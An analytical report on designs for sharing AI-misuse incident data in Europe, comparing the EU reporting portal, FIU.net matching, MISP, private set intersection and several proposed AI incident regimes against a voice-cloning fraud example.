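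The forwarding rule would need changing for AI misuse. A chatbot is on sale everywhere, so under the present rule all 27 countries would receive every report about it. A report about a fraud ring that clones voices would be better forwarded only to the countries where the victims live and where the money mules have bank accounts.

### The wider portal that governments rejected

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a much broader version, a single entry point for incident reports under many EU laws. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and financial resilience laws among those covered. Companies that report under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, would have kept their existing duties and deadlines, and the portal, with ENISA as technical operator, would have forwarded their reports to the right national body (Kennedys, *The 2025 European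 Commission EU digital omnibus package*). DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby, asked for the portal to take reports under the AI Act too (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*, 2026).

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the idea in their joint *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that companies report attacks partly to get help, and that national CERTs have spent years earning the trust this requires. They also warned that a portal holding information about the weaknesses of organisations in 27 countries would be a serious security risk, and that everyone would depend on one service staying up. Lawyers at Slaughter and May had raised a related worry in *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*, because ENISA appeared likely to keep the reports so that companies could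 retrieve them later.

By February, the Commission had offered to preserve companies' direct ties with national regulators and to give governments a formal say in the portal's design (Tar and Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*, 2026). The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still want to replace the single portal with a national entry point in each country and an EU "information point" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). They would also harmonise the rules for notifying incidents, including cross-border ones (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

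Nothing is final, because the European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused after a split in its largest party group.

The six governments make a good case on security, since a forwarding service that deletes reports after delivery would do most of the same job while holding less data that could be stolen. On convenience, they point out that most organisations operate in one country or a few, so an EU-wide portal would help only a minority. That argument applies less well to AI, because a handful of AI companies serve customers in every member state and would benefit from the portal.

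The proposed information point would be a website that tells a company where, when and how to report an incident, and stores nothing about it. This would centralise very little, but such a site might have stopped OpenAI from sending its warning about the Australian health portal to a general inbox.

### Finding common suspects without exchanging names

FIU.net comes closest to matching data across a whole continent while leaving the files where they are. It connects the EU's national FIUs, and its matching tool is called ma3tch. FCInet, a similar network for tax and financial crime investigators, uses the same tool and publishes an outline of how it works. In practice the matching happens at the national units, not at a centre:

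1. An FIU chooses which of its records to include, such as people named in reports about money mules.
2. Its software turns each person's details into a code and collects the codes in a filter.
3. The FIU decides which other units receive the filter.
4. Each recipient's software turns its own records into codes by the same method and looks for them in the filter.
5. If a code matches, the two units get in touch and decide whether to exchange the actual information.

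The filter can protect people better if several of them share each code. Suppose the software has a million possible codes for the EU's 450 million people, so about 450 people share each one. If an FIU's filter contains 10,000 of these codes, a thief who stole it could narrow the FIU's subjects down only to about 4.5 million people. But the filter would contain 1% of all codes, so a recipient that checked 5,000 unrelated names would get about 50 false matches.

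With 100 million codes, checks of the same size would produce only one false match for every two checks on average, but the thief could narrow the list to about 45,000 people. An FIU therefore has to choose between fewer wasted inquiries and better protection if the filter leaks.

This could help with the fraud ring if its money mules had accounts in two countries and banks in both had reported them. The two FIUs could then find the match without publishing lists of suspects. But the filters contain only data the FIUs hold, so they could not connect a mule to the chatbot accounts or the voice-cloning service.

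### Why Europol had to give up FIU.net

Europol, the EU's police agency, took over the technical running of FIU.net in 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU bodies handle personal data, banned Europol from continuing.

The objection concerned Europol's legal powers, not a leak. By law, Europol can process data only about certain categories of people, including suspects. Financial intelligence units work before any criminal investigation has begun, so a person in their files may not count as a suspect, and this can vary by country because the definition refers to national law. The Europol Cooperation Board, made up of national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, concluded that there was no consistent way to ensure that Europol had the power to handle everything on FIU.net. Its *Activity Report 2019-2020* (2020)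 records that the consultation concerned embedding FIU.net in SIENA, Europol's own messaging system.

The EDPS suspended the ban for a year so that FIU.net could move to another operator without shutting down. The European Commission took over the system, and an upgraded version went live on 3 February 2025 (O'Donoghue, 2025, *FIU.net goes live, sharing fincrime info among EU states*). Europol can still exchange and match data on it as a participant. *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (Official Journal of the EU, 2024) requires the Commission to hand the system over to AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, by 10 July 2027.

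FIU.net's survival is the best-documented part of its record. The number of criminals its filters have helped to find is much less clear, and in 2019 the Commission complained of recurrent technical difficulties with the system.

The dispute shows that keeping data with the nodes doesn't settle every legal question, because the body that runs the connections may be handling personal data too. A police agency that ran a matching service for AI companies would face a similar problem, because customers banned by a chatbot company are very rarely suspects in law.

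### MISP: a common format without a centre

Christophe Vandeplas, who worked on cyber defence for the Belgian military, began writing the MISP software in 2011. His colleagues were sending one another attackers' internet addresses in emails and documents, and someone then had to copy them out by hand. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, now leads MISP's development, and anyone can download and run the software.

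Each organisation keeps its own MISP server, where it records an incident as an "event" with a list of details, such as an internet address, a phone number or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The organisation chooses who may see the event: its own staff, other organisations on its server, connected servers, everyone or a named group. When organisations agree to connect their servers, the servers exchange the permitted events, and each one automatically compares new details with those it already holds.

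MISP would suit the fraud ring fairly well, because it already has fields for phone numbers, payment cards and bank accounts. If the third chatbot firm shared the ring's phone number with a group of AI companies, the other two chatbot firms could match it as soon as the event arrived, provided they kept their own customers' numbers on their MISP servers. The voice firm would learn nothing until a bank shared the mule's card.

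The drawback of its openness is that members see the details themselves, not codes. Every recipient also gets a copy that the sender can't reliably recall, and the limits on who may see an event work only if recipients respect them. This matters little for a hacker's rented server but a great deal for the phone number of a customer who might be innocent.

A shared format also does not guarantee useful content. *Helping hands* (Xander Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 people who shared suspicious websites during the pandemic. The coalition mostly collected what existing industry sources already had, and under 4% of its blocklist related to Covid-19. Strict automatic checks had kept out many websites that members submitted. But existing systems already included only about a quarter of the Covid-related websites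 when the coalition listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list. The community was most useful against a new threat that established lists did not yet cover well, and much AI misuse could reasonably be described that way.

### Have two AI firms banned the same customer?

Privacy-enhancing technologies could let companies compare their lists of banned customers without revealing the lists to one another. Suppose chatbot firms A and B have each banned an account that used the ring's phone number. They want to know whether they have banned any of the same customers, but neither wants to hand over the rest of its list.

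The simplest method is for the firms to swap hashes. The EDPS's *Newsletter (74)* (2019) explains that a hash function turns any piece of data into a code of fixed length. The same phone number gives the same code at both firms. But there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and one graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so Firm B could hash every possible phone number and work out Firm A's whole list within minutes.

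Private set intersection prevents this by giving each firm a secret key. In the simplified example below, both firms use a public rule to turn phone numbers into small numbers, and the ring's phone number becomes 4. Firm A's key is 3 and firm B's is 5. Each firm raises a number to the power of its key and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Banned customer | Starting number | After the firm's own key | After both keys |
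|---|---|---|---|
| The ring, at firm A | 4 | 18 | **3** |
| Another customer of A | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| The ring, at firm B | 4 | 12 | **3** |
| Another customer of B | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Each firm applies its key to its own list and sends the results to the other firm, which applies its key and sends them back. The order of the keys doesn't matter, because cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same result as doing it the other way round. The ring's phone therefore ends up as 3 on both lists, and the other two customers don't match. Firm B has seen only 18 and 16 from A's list, and it would need A's key to turn these back into phone numbers. With numbers this small it could find the key by trying every one, so real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long.

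The computing takes little time. If each firm has a million banned customers and each step takes a tenth of a millisecond, each firm needs a little over three minutes on a single processor core, and the two exchange roughly 130 megabytes. Google has used a related method to measure whether people who saw an advertisement went on to buy the product, without swapping customer lists with the seller. It takes longer to agree a contract, get lawyers' approval and make sure that both firms write phone numbers in the same way.

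Other technologies could answer the same question or a related one.

| Method | How it would work for A and B | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | A sends an encrypted number, B calculates whether it is on its own list without decrypting it, and A decrypts the answer | Far slower than ordinary computing |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each firm splits its data into random-looking pieces, and several servers do the calculation together | The servers' operators can recover the data if they collude |
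| Trusted hardware | Both firms send encrypted lists to a sealed part of a processor, which compares them | Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips |
| Differential privacy | The firms add random noise to a published count of the customers they have in common | It suits statistics, not questions about one customer |

Secure multi-party computation could also recover some of the advantage of a hub. Suppose A gives the ring a suspicion score of 3 and B gives it 4. A splits its score into 58 and −55, and B splits its own into −20 and 24. One server receives 58 and −20, which add up to 38. The other receives −55 and 24, which add up to −31. The two totals add up to 7, the combined score, though neither server saw either firm's score. In the earlier calculation, adding up four firms' scores raised the share of rings caught from 9% to 37%. The firms would first have to know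 that the accounts belonged together, which they could find out by matching phone numbers or cards.

Secure multi-party computation has worked with sensitive public records. In 2015 Estonian researchers used it to link about ten million tax records with more than half a million education records, to study whether students who took jobs were less likely to graduate on time. That was a single study with a fixed question, whereas a misuse monitor would need to run new queries every hour.

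### What a match gives away

None of these methods hides the answer, which can itself be sensitive. If firm B runs a chatbot for people recovering from addiction, firm A learns from a match that its customer used that service. Each firm also learns roughly how many accounts the other has banned, which could interest a competitor or a journalist.

A dishonest firm could also cheat by adding people it hasn't banned to its list. If firm A wanted to know whether B had banned a particular journalist, it could add the journalist's phone number to its own ban list and look for a match. The protocol can't prevent this because it accepts whatever A enters. An independent body could approve each entry before the comparison, or the firms could limit how often they run comparisons and keep logs for an inspector.

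Even publishing only the number of matches can reveal that a particular person has been banned. If firm A runs the comparison with 100 customers and then with the same 100 plus one more, a rise in the count shows that firm B has banned the extra person.

The technology also can't correct bad evidence. Phone companies reassign old numbers, so a match may connect an offender with the next owner of the phone. Two firms may both have banned the same innocent person, and the match will reinforce the mistake if each firm treats it as confirmation. Exact matching also misses a ring that uses a different number at each firm, so a careful offender can evade it by buying a few SIM cards.

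Coded lists may also still count as personal data. The member states' October position would add wording to the EU's data protection law on such codes and on when a person is identifiable. The final wording may determine how freely European AI firms can run these comparisons.

### Three mixed designs for AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an early combined design in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). The design would collect mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals, and reports from citizens and journalists. At the time, CSET found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents, and both relied on reports from the public. It had looked at healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reporting led to missed incidents and data that could not be compared. CSET called its design "federated", although one central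 authority would set minimum requirements for other bodies to adapt. An independent agency would investigate the most serious cases.

The citizen reports make this the most useful of the three proposals against the fraud ring, because victims could report the grandchild's voice and the bail story. A standard classification might then show that people in distant towns were reporting the same scam. But because the classification groups reports by type of harm, analysts could link the ring's accounts only if the shared fields included phone and card numbers. Companies would send those only if the mandatory category covered ordinary fraud.

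Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the rules that regulators adopted after the 2008 banking crisis. The first layer of his system is a government clearinghouse that receives reports, sorts them by severity and passes them to expert groups on cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have an agreed plan before an incident happens. The system would therefore collect reports centrally but leave much of the response to the separate groups. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

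The second layer works like the capital a bank must hold against risky loans. The riskier a system looks, the more safeguards its developer must have. One measure multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect. Another adds up the hours experts have spent trying to break the model, giving less weight to testers with limited access or close ties to the developer. A third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

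Mehta limits the system to models that laboratories use internally, so it would not cover the ring's accounts. Extending it to public products, which he calls a natural second phase, would not help much, because none of the four expert groups covers fraud and the risk measure depends on training compute. A voice-cloning model trained with a thousandth of a leading model's compute could score at most a thousandth of the maximum, even if it helped to defraud many pensioners.

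Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more centralised system. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose national security risks. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, which the company would have to report to a single government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then inspect the system and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modelled these powers on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

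Ortega restricts the regime to the most extreme threats, so it too wouldn't cover the ring. However, its definition of an incident could be useful elsewhere, because it doesn't require a certain number of deaths. A voice-cloning firm might claim that nobody can copy a voice without the speaker's consent. A single grandchild's voice cloned without consent would disprove the claim and trigger a report. The firm would still have to learn of the cloning, and in the ring's case it saw nothing suspicious until a bank or a victim told it. Ortega suggests that consumers and downstream developers may need a way to report as well.

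### Who acts, who waits and who runs the centre

Mixed designs can blur responsibility, because each body that holds part of a case may leave it to the others, as Sagan warned. The EU portal for product flaws reduces this problem by assigning one CERT to receive each report, but the manufacturer has to work out which one, and a wrong choice may invalidate the report. MISP gives no single body this job, so an organisation can share a warning that nobody acts on. On FIU.net, it was unclear who could be the operator, and the EDPS took almost four years to settle that Europol lacked the power to run the network. Mehta's plans of action, agreed in advance, are a sensible way to assign responsibility for the response itself. An AI misuse network could similarly make one node the lead on each case, perhaps the first to receive a victim's complaint.

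The slowest member can delay the combined answer. If each of 27 national units independently answers a request within a day 95% of the time, all 27 will do so only about 25% of the time (0.95<sup>27</sup>). An investigator who needs answers only from the two countries where the ring banks would get both within a day about 90% of the time. The delay is therefore worst for questions that need answers from every country, such as whether a suspect has accounts anywhere in Europe.

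Agreeing on rules takes even longer. FIU.net is more than two decades old, yet AMLA finalised common templates for exchanges between FIUs only in July 2026. Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026) notes that some of the technical rules won't apply until July 2028. MISP grew without universal agreement because any two organisations could choose to connect. Manufacturers have 24 hours to report through the EU portal, but after that a report moves only as fast as the first CERT forwards it.

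The last objection is that a small coordinator may grow into a hub. IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live* reports that AMLA planned to have about 80 staff at the end of 2025 and about 430 two years later. According to PwC Legal, AMLA will coordinate joint analyses by national FIUs, review their work, and build a central database and a data analytics platform. From 2028 it will also directly supervise 40 high-risk firms (Transparency International EU, 2026). EU legislators chose these powers openly, so this isn't function creep as Koops defines it, and much of the new database concerns supervision, not FIUs' files on suspects. Still, AMLA will have many other jobs besides hosting the FIUs' connections.

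ENISA's portal shows that the nodes can resist centralisation. The Commission's wider portal would have sent far more reports through the agency, but the member states used their vote on the law to block it. AI companies and banks would have no such veto over a national coordinator. If the coordinator began as a matching service and later gained supervisory powers like AMLA's, firms would be reporting their own failures to a body that could fine them, and they would probably report less.
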